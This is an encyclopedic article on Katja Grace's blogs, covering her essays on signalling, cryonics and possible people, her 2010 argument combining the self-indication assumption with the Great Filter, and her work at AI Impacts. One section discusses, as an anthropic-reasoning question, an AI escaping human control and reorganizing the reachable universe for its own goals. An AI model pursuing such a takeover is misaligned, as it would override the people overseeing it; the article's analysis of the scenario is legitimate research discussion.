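# Katja Grace's blog Meteuphoric and its successor World Spirit Sock Puppet

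## How Meteuphoric began, and its essays on economics and rationality

Katja Grace is a researcher and essayist who leads AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence and expert surveys on the future of artificial intelligence. She has also kept a personal blog since the late 2000s. The blog, first called Meteuphoric, covered economics, rationality, the oddities of social life, and anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, and from where and when one exists. *Yet another world spirit sock puppet* (Grace, 2020) announced its successor, World Spirit Sock Puppet.

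Grace was a student in the blog's early years. *Katja Grace*, a short Lifeboat Foundation biography from that time, places her at the Fenner School of Environment and Society, part of the Australian National University, where she had already earned a science degree. She had also been a visiting fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and the Singularity Institute, an American non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Besides her work on anthropic reasoning, which led to the blog's best-known posts in 2010, the biography lists eight essays on varied subjects, including *When is investment procrastination?* and *Externalizing between conformers*.

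Meteuphoric was closely connected to two other sites, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. According to its *About* page, Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about how people can make their beliefs more accurate despite their biases, including the bias of thinking they have already corrected for the others. It had a few dozen authors, but most posts came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new sister site, LessWrong, and Hanson ran Overcoming Bias alone for the next three years. In 2012 he wanted more time to write a book, so Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined as co-bloggers. In 2013 Hanson changed his mind about his working habits, and the blog became a personal one again. Grace has long published her posts on LessWrong as well as on her own site, and a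 good part of the criticism of her essays comes from readers there.

### Signals and what they cost

Writers in this circle often return to signalling, an idea from economics. Signalling means doing something costly because it shows others a quality they cannot observe directly. LessWrong's *Signaling* page quotes a definition by the blogger Yvain, which rightly emphasizes that the action must be less costly, or more likely, when the message is true than when it is false.

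For example, suppose employers cannot tell careful workers from careless ones, and pay $20,000 more to anyone who holds a certain certificate. The course teaches nothing useful, and completing it costs a careful person $10,000 in time and tedium and a careless person $30,000. Careful workers gain $10,000 by enrolling, while careless workers would lose $10,000, so they don't enrol. Only careful people then hold the certificate, and employers are right to pay more for it. This works because the reward lies between the two costs. If someone shortens the course so that the costs fall to $5,000 and $15,000, both kinds of worker enrol and employers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

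In *Multidimensional signaling*, from October 2017, Grace looks at what happens when a signal depends on more than one thing. Ugly clothes suggest poor taste, but the wearer may be short of money or may not care. Similarly, a student whose poor grades suggest low ability may have had more urgent things to do. Almost any signal improves if the sender can put more money, time or self-control into it. Grace asks whether, if good clothes require both wealth and taste, observers will come to believe that wealth and taste go together even where they are unrelated.

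Take a hundred people, half of them rich and half of them tasteful, with no connection between the two.

| | Good taste | Bad taste |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 25, in pretty clothes | 25, in ugly clothes |
| Poor | 25, in ugly clothes | 25, in ugly clothes |

Everyone in pretty clothes is both rich and tasteful. Of the 75 people in ugly clothes, only a third are rich and only a third are tasteful. An observer who sorts people by their clothes could easily come to stereotype the rich as tasteful and the poor as tasteless, and would then misjudge the 25 poor people who have good taste. Grace worries that this happens across a huge range of signals, making poverty and a lack of willpower look much worse than they are.

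A LessWrong reader took this for Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated traits look opposed among people selected for some mixture of both. Another pointed out that Grace was describing the reverse, and the first reader agreed. The table shows both effects. Clothes make wealth and taste seem to go together across all hundred people, but among those in ugly clothes, none of the rich have taste while half of the poor do.

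A harder objection came from a commenter who called the problem "ill-posed". The commenter argued that taste is useful and useful traits bring connections and money, so taste and wealth must be correlated, and the effect would not exist in a world where they were independent. Grace replied that the effect needs no such correlation. It needs only that money can buy the signal, and a rich person with terrible taste can always pay for somebody else's. Her logic seems right, but the size of the mistake is still unclear, since observers who link wealth and taste may be partly correct. Two other comments bear on its size. One was that people who attempt a given style tend to have similar incomes, so wealth may explain little of who wears it well. The other was that free time helps with clothes, wit and grades just as money does, yet people don't obviously think better of those who have a lot of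 it. Grace offers no measurements. When a reader summed up her question as whether people infer that taste and wealth go together, she replied that her weak guess was yes, but that she was not sure.

Four months later she turned from how signals affect observers to how they burden society. *Replacing expensive costly signals* (February 2018) is about why wasteful signals survive when people can think of less wasteful ones. Grace argues that the first people to try a substitute look suspicious. If a candidate has a strange online course instead of a degree, an employer may reasonably guess that the candidate would have done especially badly at university. As long as employers think so, good candidates avoid the online course, which keeps the employers' guess accurate.

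Her remedy is to let people carry on with the old signal, but pay those who are outstanding in the quality both signals advertise to adopt the new one as well. Employers then see the new signal only on the CVs of outstanding people and learn to treat it as the better sign. After that, someone who can't do both should prefer the new one. If the new signal is no better than the old one in itself, its extra prestige will fade once the subsidy ends, but by then many people will have switched.

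Grace's example is a half-day test that predicts very accurately how well someone would do in an MIT undergraduate degree. The organisers would first offer it, with prizes, to people who are taking the degree anyway. Once the best graduates have listed their results for a few years, an ambitious school leaver could take the test and skip the degree, missing only the four years with other MIT students. Grace concedes that people might end up doing both the test and the degree for ever.

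The best reply came from a reader named Qiaochu, who drew on Bryan Caplan's book about education to argue that the scheme fails if a degree partly signals conformity. Someone who skips university for a new test shows a willingness to depart from the norm, and no test result can undo that. A LessWrong reviewer who later nominated the essay said the exchange had changed how they thought about education. The objection applies only where an employer wants someone who will follow the usual path. Grace's proposal still holds for qualities that a test can measure, such as mathematical ability.

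Economists disagree about whether cheap signals can work. A post on the economics website Econlib discusses the claim that when signalling gets cheaper, people just signal harder or in some other way. Its author doubts this, arguing that only the difference in cost between those who have the trait and those who lack it matters. A cheap substitute for a diamond ring fails because it is cheap for the uncommitted too. By that standard, the half-day test works if weak students cannot pass it, but half a day shows little about who will keep working for four years. Hanson discussed the same general problem in *Toward Better Signals*, where a commenter suggested that a bank card with its PIN is a nearly ideal signal because it costs the owner almost nothing and an impostor a great deal.

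### Frozen husbands and possible people

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Aschwin de Wolf, Chana de Wolf and Mike Federowicz (2008), in *Is That What Love is?*, described how often it provokes intense hostility from partners, mostly wives and girlfriends. When the *New York Times* covered the subject, Hanson responded in *Modern Male Sati* by comparing such wives to a society that burned widows on their husbands' pyres. Grace wrote about the same hostility in *Why do 'respectable' women want dead husbands?*. The discussion appears to date from 2010, because a commenter mentions the runaway oil well in the Gulf of Mexico.

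Grace finds the hostility baffling. People usually think it is evil to want someone dead, especially a spouse, and they seldom care what anyone plans to do in the distant future. They will change religion or overlook homicidal tendencies for love. Women as a group don't particularly dislike medical spending. She considers nine explanations, including her own circle's, and finds them all inadequate. She doubts that cost is the problem, since families pay for expensive funerals. A dislike of long shots would explain why wives lack enthusiasm, but hardly why they are furious.

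The most obvious explanation is that most people who want cryonics are heterosexual men, and Grace compares it with some figures. She counted four men among the partners who interfered in about ninety recorded cases between 1978 and 1986, while roughly a quarter of the members of Alcor, a cryonics organisation, were women. If husbands objected as readily as wives, one might expect about twenty men among the ninety. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the membership share seems to be a later figure than the cases, and a commenter noted that many women in cryonics are wives who followed their husbands into it, so their husbands had no reason to object.

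Several readers thought Grace had dismissed the right answer. She had considered the idea that cryonics looks like a one-way ticket to somewhere else, and had asked why the wife would not go too. The readers replied that the husband had bought his ticket without her. They distinguished a man who says he would love to live in Antarctica but won't go without his wife from one who has booked a seat only for himself. On this signalling explanation, the arrangement shows a lack of commitment that the wife could not otherwise see. Another commenter tested the explanation with the case of a dying woman whose husband is also dying, but could be cured by a $100,000 operation. He too would be paying to outlive her, yet few wives would want to stop him, or at least few would admit it.

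Mitchell Porter, also in the comments, disputed the premise. Grace had written that the likeness between opposing cryonics and wanting someone dead was too clear for anyone to miss. But a wife who is sure that cryonics cannot work believes her husband will be dead either way, and sees cryonics as an expensive delusion. This is the strongest point in the thread because it removes most of the puzzle, though not all of it. De Wolf and his co-authors observed that even wives who had once been amenable often turned hostile as their husbands became more active in cryonics, and disbelief alone would not explain the change. That pattern fits better with resentment of a club that takes up the husband's time, an explanation Grace dismissed.

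She ends by asking readers for more ideas. She also warns wives that if they object out of fear of what others will think, she deeply disrespects them for it, since some disapproval from the other side might help.

*Mistakes with nonexistent people* takes up a question that underlies the cryonics essay, whether it makes sense to care about the interests of people who could exist but don't. Grace declines to say whether one should. She aims to correct two errors that she kept encountering in conversation.

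One error is to treat value as a property of a state of affairs, when it belongs to the comparison between the options in a choice. Critics say that one cannot worry about infinitely many unborn people. Grace answers that nobody has to, because people who will not exist whatever we do are irrelevant. The choice concerns only those who would exist under one option but not another. The other error is to think we can know nothing about what is not the case. If Grace has not baked you a cake, it has no flavour, but you can still guess that if she did bake one, it would more likely be chocolate than fish. Similarly, you can guess that a child, if born, would probably like music and food and find life good, and would probably not be tormented by wanting six to be prime.

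The cake example resolves the second error, but the first is harder. Grace writes that calling someone worse off for not existing means saying that they have more utility in the worlds where they do exist. But in the other worlds there is no person to have any level of utility, and assigning them zero utility assumes the point in dispute. Some philosophers avoid the comparison by treating existence as a benefit that is good for a person without being better than an alternative. They then have to explain how to weigh such benefits against benefits to people already alive, and whether a reason to create someone could ever outweigh a reason to save someone.

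### The same method in 2025

On 27 May 2025 Grace published an essay on the newer blog that could have appeared on Meteuphoric fifteen years earlier. *Association taxes are collusion subsidies* starts from the ordinary social rule that if Alice spends time with Bob, and Bob turns out to be objectionable, people may blame Alice, even with no sign that she took part in anything. Once Alice is visibly involved with Bob, her standing therefore rises and falls a little with his, which gives her a reason to help his reputation and keep his faults quiet. People mostly learn of someone's minor faults by being close to them, so by the time Alice is in a position to notice Bob's, she already has a reason not to mention them. The rule exists to punish vice by punishing those who fail to shun it, but it also discourages the people most likely to know about the vice from speaking up. Grace allows that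 the rule may still be worth having.

A reader on LessWrong thought that guilt by association mostly has the opposite effect. People rarely blame the person who exposes a wrong, so Alice has a reason to report Bob before somebody else does. Who is right depends on how likely exposure is and how much reputation Alice saves by speaking up. Let L be the reputation she loses if Bob's fault comes out through someone else, p the chance that this happens, and r the share of the loss she avoids by reporting him herself. She loses pL on average if she stays silent and (1 − r)L if she speaks, so silence is better for her when p is smaller than 1 − r. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent and speaking up halves the loss, she loses 0.1L on average by staying silent and 0.5L by speaking. Speaking up is better for her if the crime is serious and will probably surface, and people don't blame the whistleblower.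 Grace's argument therefore holds best for small wrongs, which is how she frames it.

Later in the thread, readers compromised on the view that Alice may gain by exposing her friend, but she hurts everyone else connected to him. Since most of her friends know one another, they will punish her for it.

Grace ends by predicting that people would publicly report small wrongs more often if spending time with someone implied less endorsement of them. *Cancelled by Association*, an article in the business school INSEAD's publication INSEAD Knowledge, gives her premise some support. It describes research in which stigma appears to spread from wrongdoers even to their acquaintances, and more strongly in close-knit cultures. On Grace's account, people in those cultures should report each other's minor faults less. If they reported them as often or more often, that would be evidence against her. A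 low rate would prove little, because close-knit cultures probably also prize loyalty, which keeps people quiet even when their reputations aren't at risk. A better test would compare Bob's secret friends with open friends who are just as fond of him, since her mechanism works only through visible ties. The secret friends should be readier to speak, and if they weren't, affection would explain the silence that Grace attributes to reputation. A reader on her site questioned whether any of this is bad, and said that less public airing of small wrongs would be welcome.

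These essays are short. LessWrong gives both of the signalling essays a reading time of one minute, and the 2025 essay has fewer than 300 words. The characters are Alice and Bob, or X, Y and Z, and the examples involve clothes, cake and friends. Only the cryonics essay contains a count of anything. Grace tends to end without settling the question. The 2025 essay ends with a prediction, the essay on possible people with a request for better arguments, and the plan for replacing degrees with the worry that it may not survive more than an hour's thought. The LessWrong moderator who featured *Multidimensional signaling* said that the idea alone would probably not have earned it the place, and cited its length ("it's no longer than it needs to be"), its clear examples and its hand-drawn diagram.

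## The 2010 argument that the Great Filter lies ahead of us

The best-known post on Meteuphoric, *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010), appeared on 23 March 2010. It argued that civilizations like ours will probably fail to spread through space, and that human extinction is therefore more likely than it seems. The argument combines the absence of visible alien civilizations with a rule for reasoning from one's own existence. Many people had adopted that rule because it counters an older argument for the same conclusion.

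### Reasoning from one's own existence

Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The two main rules of anthropic reasoning lead to different probabilities that the coin landed heads. Mark Xu takes this case from the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*.

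The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) treats you as a random draw from a set of observers called the reference class, which here is everyone God creates. Under SSA, a possible world is more probable in proportion to the fraction of its reference class whom you could be. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. So you should be 99 per cent sure of heads.

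Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a possible world is more probable in proportion to the number of observers in it whom you could be. Both worlds have ten people in the first ten rooms, so if you are in one of those rooms, heads and tails are equally likely. Before you look at your room number, SIA makes tails a hundred times more likely than heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing a low number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

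In the Doomsday argument, the rooms become places in the order of human births. Heads means that humanity dies out soon, and tails means that it lasts and grows to huge numbers. Our early place in the order is then evidence that few people will come after us. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* traces the argument to Brandon Carter and Leslie, with independent versions by two others, and offers SIA as the answer. People who reason by SIA go back to whatever they believed before, rather than expecting the early end that SSA implies.

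Few people are happy with one consequence of SIA, though, known as the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. If physicists have two equally good theories, and one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other, SIA makes that theory a trillion times more likely. A philosopher who accepts SIA can therefore tell the physicists not to bother with the experiment that would decide between them. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA, judged them flawed or at best inconclusive, and advised opponents of the Doomsday argument to look for a different objection to it.

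### Three worlds with three planets

The Great Filter is Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to produce a civilization that spreads through space. Space looks dead, so something must stop nearly every planet from producing such a civilization. The obstacle may be behind us, if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilizations at our level hardly ever expand.

Grace compares three possible worlds, which start out equally likely. Each has three planets and three stages of development, and we are at the middle stage. Just one planet in each world reaches the last stage, since we see no other civilizations but have no reason to think expansion is impossible. The worlds differ only in the stage at which the other two planets get stuck.

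| Filter lies | Planets reaching simple life | Planets reaching our stage | Planets that spread through space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before life | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| before intelligence | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| before space colonization | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Counting one observer for each planet at each stage, SIA first weights the worlds by their total populations, 3:5:7. Taking into account that you are at the middle stage changes the ratio to 1:1:3. This raises the chance that the filter is still ahead from a third to three fifths. Three planets is an unrealistically small number. With N planets the chance is N/(N + 2), which is already 98 per cent for a hundred.

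The post does not work through the example under SSA, but this is easy to do from the table. If the reference class includes all three stages, the fractions at our stage are 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7, and the probability of a late filter is about 45 per cent. If the class includes only our stage and the next, the fractions are 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4, which gives 43 per cent. If it includes only our own stage, every fraction is 1 and the probabilities don't change. Adding planets raises the probability of a late filter much less than it does under SIA. Even with all stages in the class, that probability never exceeds 60 per cent.

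In a follow-up post, Grace explained why SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday argument but not this one. She separated two ways in which worlds can differ. They can contain different numbers of people you know you are not, such as future generations, or different numbers of people you might be. Using SIA amounts to using SSA and then multiplying each world's probability by its total population. In the ordinary Doomsday argument, every world has exactly one person with your birth rank, so SSA divides by the total population and SIA multiplies by it again, which restores the original probabilities. But where worlds differ in how many people you might be, SSA already favours worlds with more of them, and the multiplication adds to the effect. The Great Filter involves both kinds of difference, because we know neither how many civilizations have reached our level nor how many will get further. In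 the table, multiplying SSA's 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 by the total populations of 3, 5 and 7 gives SIA's ratio of 1:1:3.

Later in 2010 Grace finished an honours thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace 2010), which added a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), proposed by the statistician Radford Neal. FNC weights each possible world by the chance that someone in it has exactly your experiences. A larger population of people broadly like you raises that chance, so FNC usually agrees with SIA. Grace found that both rules reliably raise the estimated risk of extinction, while the effect of SSA depends on the reference class. If the class includes our successors, the result is much like the ordinary Doomsday argument. If it includes earlier forms of life, SSA also makes a filter between those forms and us less likely, which is why the probability of the "before intelligence"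 world in the table drops from 33 to 21 per cent when all stages count.

Grace concluded that we should become more pessimistic even without knowing which rule is correct, so long as we are confident that one of them is. This seems right about the direction of the change, at least for anyone whose reference class extends beyond our own stage, but the size of the change depends heavily on the rule. An SIA believer with a hundred planets is nearly certain of a late filter, while an SSA believer has raised its probability from a third to something over a half. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) argues that if the universe contains many civilizations, the usual Doomsday argument fails, but our early birth rank remains more likely in a universe where most civilizations are short-lived. As with SSA, the result is moderate, and for many reasonable priors it is only mildly pessimistic.

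### Early replies

Hanson accepted the argument. In *Very Bad News* he recalled that he had rejected the Doomsday argument in 1998 and adopted SIA instead, and that in 2008 he had used SIA to help explain why time has a direction. Grace had now shown that SIA implied doom. "I now drastically increase my estimate of our existential risk," he wrote, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future prospects. He also became much keener on building refuges.

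A LessWrong writer who at first saw no flaw in the argument soon changed his mind. He imagined two early-filter worlds and two late-filter worlds, with one world in each pair having twice as many civilizations as the other. SIA doubles the weight of the world with more civilizations in each pair, so the odds of an early versus a late filter stay the same. With some other priors, SIA raised the chance of an early filter from 10 to 12 per cent.

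Grace replied that for worlds of any given size SIA still favours the late filter, and that the critic had only offset this by making the early-filter worlds bigger. The same trick would block ordinary inferences. Suppose one urn holds only odd-numbered balls and another holds both odd and even ones. If someone draws a few balls from one of them and gets number 17, that is evidence for the odd urn, because 17 is about twice as likely to come up there. Assuming that people draw twice as many balls from the mixed urn would cancel that evidence, but you would need a reason to assume that.

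The critic's point about timing is harder to dismiss. In some possible galaxies, life starts late everywhere, nothing filters it, and many civilizations are now at our level but haven't had time to spread. SIA favours those galaxies too, and their civilizations aren't doomed. Another reader replied that this requires a suspicious coincidence, since civilizations would have to be rare until almost exactly now. If they were already common a million years ago, one of them should have expanded by now. The critic guessed that a proper study of the priors would show that SIA does increase the chance of doom, but only a little.

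Brian Tomasik, who writes on ethics and anthropic reasoning, raised a different doubt and then withdrew it. In *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* he pointed out that we know so much about Earth, including its mass, its soil and the history of its life, that nobody on another planet nearby could have our exact experiences. Every hypothesis that includes us therefore includes us once, and the number of other civilizations seems not to matter. He decided that he had been wrong to compare hypotheses that already assumed we exist on Earth. Suppose there are four planets, and life arises on one of them if the filter is early and on all four if it is late. The chance that Earth has life, and so that you exist, is then 25% if the filter is early and 100% if it is late, and Grace's whole update comes from this difference.

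### Models of expanding civilizations

The study that the LessWrong critic had hoped for came eleven years later, from a physicist and a philosopher. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, credit Grace with the earlier argument and build a different model, which takes account of time. Civilizations like ours appear at random at a rate γ. A fraction q of them go on to spread between galaxies, at a speed v, and fill every galaxy they reach. We could only have arisen in a place where nobody had arrived first. The number of observers in our position is therefore proportional to

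γ × e^(−γqv³s),

where the exponential is the share of space that is still empty today and s is a constant that depends on the history of the cosmos.

SIA weights each combination of γ, q and v by this number. Nobody knows γ to within many orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord give every order of magnitude the same prior probability. This makes the prior proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Summing the remaining expression over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s). So under SIA, you divide your prior probability for each value of q by q and rescale. If you thought it equally likely that half of all civilizations expand and that only one in twenty do, you should now be 91 per cent confident that only one in twenty do. The size of this effect depends on how widely Olson and Ord spread the prior for γ.

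Some of Grace's readers had objected that failing to colonize space is not the same as dying out, since a civilization might prefer to stay home. Olson and Ord address this by splitting q into the chance that a civilization survives and the chance that it expands if it survives. The same division applies to each part. Both a benign explanation and extinction become more likely.

Olson and Ord also propose a test, which is unusual in this literature. SIA divides the probability of each top speed v by v³, so someone who initially thought a tenth of the speed of light and nine tenths equally likely should become 99.9 per cent sure of the slower one. If fast interstellar craft turn out to be practical, that would discredit the prediction about speed and, with it, the one about extinction. The test has a weakness, because a complete search of the sky that found nobody would cancel the shift in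 v but not the shift in q. Olson and Ord leave open how much of such a search astronomers have in effect already done. The more they have done, the less we could infer from a fast spacecraft about our chances of survival.

Tristan Cook added more detail, including the difficult steps in evolution and the lifetimes of habitable planets, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. "Grabby" civilizations expand fast and visibly change the space they control. Cook found the same split by q. In the simulated world that best fitted the evidence, about 2.5 per cent of civilizations like ours expanded. His prior ruled out anything below 1 per cent, so the model cannot show how much further the figure might fall. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was below 0.1 per cent, compared with 64 to 95 per cent under SSA. SIA therefore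 predicts a future full of life that probably won't descend from us.

### Simulated observers

The most damaging reply accepts SIA. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, discusses Grace's argument. It takes no position on SIA, but argues that anyone who accepts it must also consider computer simulations. Xu, drawing on interviews with Shulman, later set out the objection in full. A civilization that filled a galaxy could use a small fraction of its resources to simulate huge numbers of people who see what we see. If it simulated a trillion times as many such people as would really live in a galaxy of doomed young civilizations, SIA would favour expansion and simulation over Grace's doom by a trillion to one. Modest doubt that simulated people would be conscious makes little difference at such odds.

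On this view we are almost certainly in a simulation. SIA requires enough expansion outside the simulation to use most of the available resources, but beyond that it tells us little about how many young civilizations fail. Cook's results are consistent with this. If each expanding civilization simulates a fixed number of people in our position, the number of such people is proportional to q, and this extra factor cancels the division by q.

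A commenter on LessWrong defended Grace by asking which reality we care about. If we assume that we are not simulated, we can leave simulated copies out of the calculation, and the original argument applies again. If we are simulated, we should still not expect to reach the stars, because simulating a galactic civilization takes far more computing power than simulating a young planet, and our simulation will probably end first. Another commenter added that we should plan as if we are real, because our choices matter much more in that case. The argument then still works as a guide to action, but only if we set aside the conclusion that SIA supports most strongly, which is that we are simulated. Xu, who does not endorse SIA, could fairly ask why someone who does may set that conclusion aside.

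In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) object that FNC is as presumptuous as SIA. A woman who has spent her life in a cell, and reasons only from her own existence, could become 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. They multiply FNC's probability that somebody with her exact memories exists by the probability that a random draw from all observers would pick her. More observers raise the first probability and lower the second, so their method no longer favours a crowded universe, though the ordinary Doomsday argument still holds under it.

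For Grace's three worlds, this rule gives the same answers as SSA, so the probability of a late filter rises to about 45 per cent rather than 60. Brewer and colleagues also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions that matter, provided the class is large enough for the question. That condition would exclude the narrow class that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If they are right, Grace's pessimism is justified but the near-certainty is not.

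### Why AI looked like a smaller threat

In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argued that people who accept SIA should worry less about AI relative to dangers that destroy a civilization and leave nothing spreading through space. An AI that escaped human control and reorganized the reachable universe to suit its own goals might be terrible for us, but it would count as passing the entire Great Filter, because dead matter would have given rise to something that spreads. If anyone within range had already built such an AI, our part of the universe would look different. So if we are about to build one, we are the first, and the whole filter is behind us. That puts us in one of the first two rows of the table, which SIA makes improbable.

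Under SSA, by contrast, the answer depends on whether AIs belong to the reference class. If they do, their enormous numbers would make our own position very unusual, so we should not expect the takeover. If they don't, an AI that cut human history short would make our position more typical, so we should expect it.

A later LessWrong post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means unfriendly AI), made a related point without using SIA. It argued that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think that AI that expands into space is the main danger, and vice versa. One commenter replied that people worried about AI had never offered it as an explanation for why we see no alien civilizations. They can consistently believe that intelligent life is extremely rare and that it usually meets disaster once it builds powerful machines. An AI that killed its makers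 but did not spread into space would also still work as a filter.

Another reader suggested that an AI expanding at almost the speed of light would arrive just behind its own image, so anyone it had not yet reached would see an empty sky. The reply was that if this happened often, most of the available space would have been taken long ago, and civilizations with empty skies would mostly have arisen earlier than ours. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) quantifies the problem for self-replicating probes. If just one galaxy in a billion had ever launched probes that travel at close to the speed of light, half the universe would be full of them by now.

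That paper finds that such probes become more plausible under SIA, because they would explain why a universe rich in observers looks so quiet. The apparent conflict with Grace's argument comes from the paper's assumption that probes appear in fixed proportion to civilizations. Grace, like Olson and Ord, lets the proportion vary, and SIA then lowers it.

The strength of the inference about AI depends heavily on SIA. One commenter on Grace's work began with a 20 per cent chance that intelligence is common and visible, 5 per cent that it is common but hidden, 5 per cent that it often arises and destroys itself, and 70 per cent that it is rare. Ruling out visible aliens raises self-destruction only to 6.25 per cent and rarity to 87.5 per cent, which offers no reassurance about AI. Applying SIA as well reduces the chance of rarity almost to zero and leaves hidden aliens and self-destruction at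 about 50 per cent each. The commenter left simulations out of that estimate. If they are included, SIA makes it very likely that somebody has already built AI or something comparable, because the simulations would need something to run them.

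## From WordPress to an independent site and Substack

Meteuphoric was a WordPress blog. Grace was still publishing there in October 2017 and February 2018, when she wrote the two essays on signalling, and LessWrong's copies of them linked back to it. By 2020 she also had a Tumblr blog, Worldly Positions.

Among the posts she later picked out from Worldly Positions is one in which she uses Minecraft, a game where players dig and build in a computer-generated landscape, to think about what the ego is made of. Another starts with the idea of home and moves on to warmth and coldness, the sincerity of old advertisements, and why negativity is deep. Judging by these two, the Tumblr blog was looser and more personal than Meteuphoric, and less concerned with defending an argument.

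### A site to build and repair

On 25 October 2020 Grace announced a third blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, without explaining the name. She had put the site together herself with little experience of the tools. She didn't fully understand how it worked, but she hadn't understood WordPress or Tumblr either, and this time the mistakes were her own and she could fix them. She compared this to being confused about why your cake is still liquid, which she preferred to being confused about why your computer can't recognize your printer.

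Grace planned to keep the older blogs open, writing on the new site and cross-posting to each of the others whatever suited it. The announcement itself probably reached LessWrong through Meteuphoric, since it is labelled there as a Meteuphoric post, although World Spirit Sock Puppet is named in the text as the source. People who followed Grace on Meteuphoric or LessWrong could therefore carry on as before.

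The new site did not support comments yet, and Grace asked anyone with views on how to add them to tweet at her. Only two people replied on LessWrong. One had no Twitter account and wanted an RSS feed, which lets a program collect new posts automatically. The other had found the feed at the bottom of the home page.

Grace added a Substack edition, called "world spirit sock stack", within about two years. It existed by 23 December 2022, when a forum post recommending one of her essays linked to the Substack copy. Substack emails new posts to subscribers and has built-in comments, both of which the home-made site had lacked. However, using it meant that Grace again depended on software she could not repair.

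Grace moved the Tumblr archive of Worldly Positions to Substack because people could not easily browse the old posts without logging in to Tumblr, which struck her as pretty bad. She followed Substack's import instructions, and the import mostly worked, but Substack also published her unfinished drafts. She rushed to take them down and afterwards wondered whether they had really been published. But the drafts had "unpublish" buttons, which she took as fairly strong evidence that they had.

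The accident did little harm. She seemed never to have drafted anything that would much embarrass another person, and the most embarrassing material for her was "bad and abortive poetry". Because of it, she also found a few decent drafts to finish. She was on a retreat and short of stimulation, so she welcomed the adrenaline.

### What Meteuphoric means now

Both older names are still headings in the Substack menu. Grace imported the Worldly Positions archive, which explains that heading. Meteuphoric is more confusing because new writing appears under it. On 25 April 2026 she published *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (Grace, 2026), an essay on why AI differs from earlier technologies. It has "Meteuphoric" above the title and a note below the date that world spirit sock stack cross-posted it. Meteuphoric therefore appears to be a separate publication from which the Substack edition took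 the essay.

It is more likely a section of the Substack edition. Another copy of the essay has an address on Grace's own Substack, and the essay ends with thanks for reading world spirit sock stack and an invitation to subscribe to it. The invitation also remains in the copy on the AI Impacts blog, which has no Meteuphoric heading in its menu. If Grace had written the essay for a separate publication called Meteuphoric, she would more naturally have invited people to subscribe to that. The line about cross-posting therefore probably means that she sent the essay from her Substack to AI Impacts. The credit on the AI Impacts copy is to "world spirit sock puppet" instead of "sock stack", so she seems to have used the site's name for the Substack edition too.

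The Meteuphoric heading was in the menu by about mid-2025, though Grace may have added it well before that. The arrangement resembles her 2020 plan, with the two old blogs now sections of the new one. But the name Meteuphoric no longer identifies a period or a subject, since an essay entirely about AI now appears under it with the posts on cryonics and possible people.

### AI Impacts

AI Impacts began in about 2014, when Meteuphoric was still Grace's main blog. Grace describes herself on her website as its co-founder, and lists signalling, anthropic reasoning and forecasting among her research topics. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, profiled the project while Grace was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, where she had once been a visiting fellow. According to the profile,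 the project aimed to find and carry out cost-effective research on when and how AI will affect society.

Grace discussed the work at length in 2021 with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. In Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she said that if you are heading into an unknown danger, it is often better to be able to see it. The questions she most wanted to answer, such as whether AI might drive humanity extinct, are too hard to answer directly, so AI Impacts repeatedly splits each one into smaller questions until it reaches something a researcher can look up.

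One such question was whether fairly good cotton gins, machines that separate cotton fibre from its seeds, existed before Eli Whitney's famous one. This bears on AI because some people expect a sudden leap in what machines can do, and it helps to know how often other technologies have leapt and under what conditions. Grace told Filan that people kept saying AI would pass quickly from below human level to far above it, as it supposedly had at narrower tasks. When she looked at such tasks, she often found that the passage took decades. Chess programs took about 50 years to go from roughly amateur level to surpassing the best players.

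She also gave a more personal reason for working on so much history. Her background in human ecology and philosophy left her less well equipped to run projects that required detailed knowledge of machine learning. She had brought much the same training to Meteuphoric, and she chose AI questions that suited it.

But the two kinds of writing were meant to work differently. AI Impacts kept a large spreadsheet of possible projects. The last time it made a serious effort to choose among them, everyone scored the projects and then debated the ones they disagreed on. Grace preferred projects that added a fact to what people knew. She argued that readers have to trust an author's judgment to use an overall opinion, but they can fit a fact about cotton gins into what they already believe. Each page on the AI Impacts site was supposed to open with its main finding and then support it, a pattern few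 of her blog essays follow.

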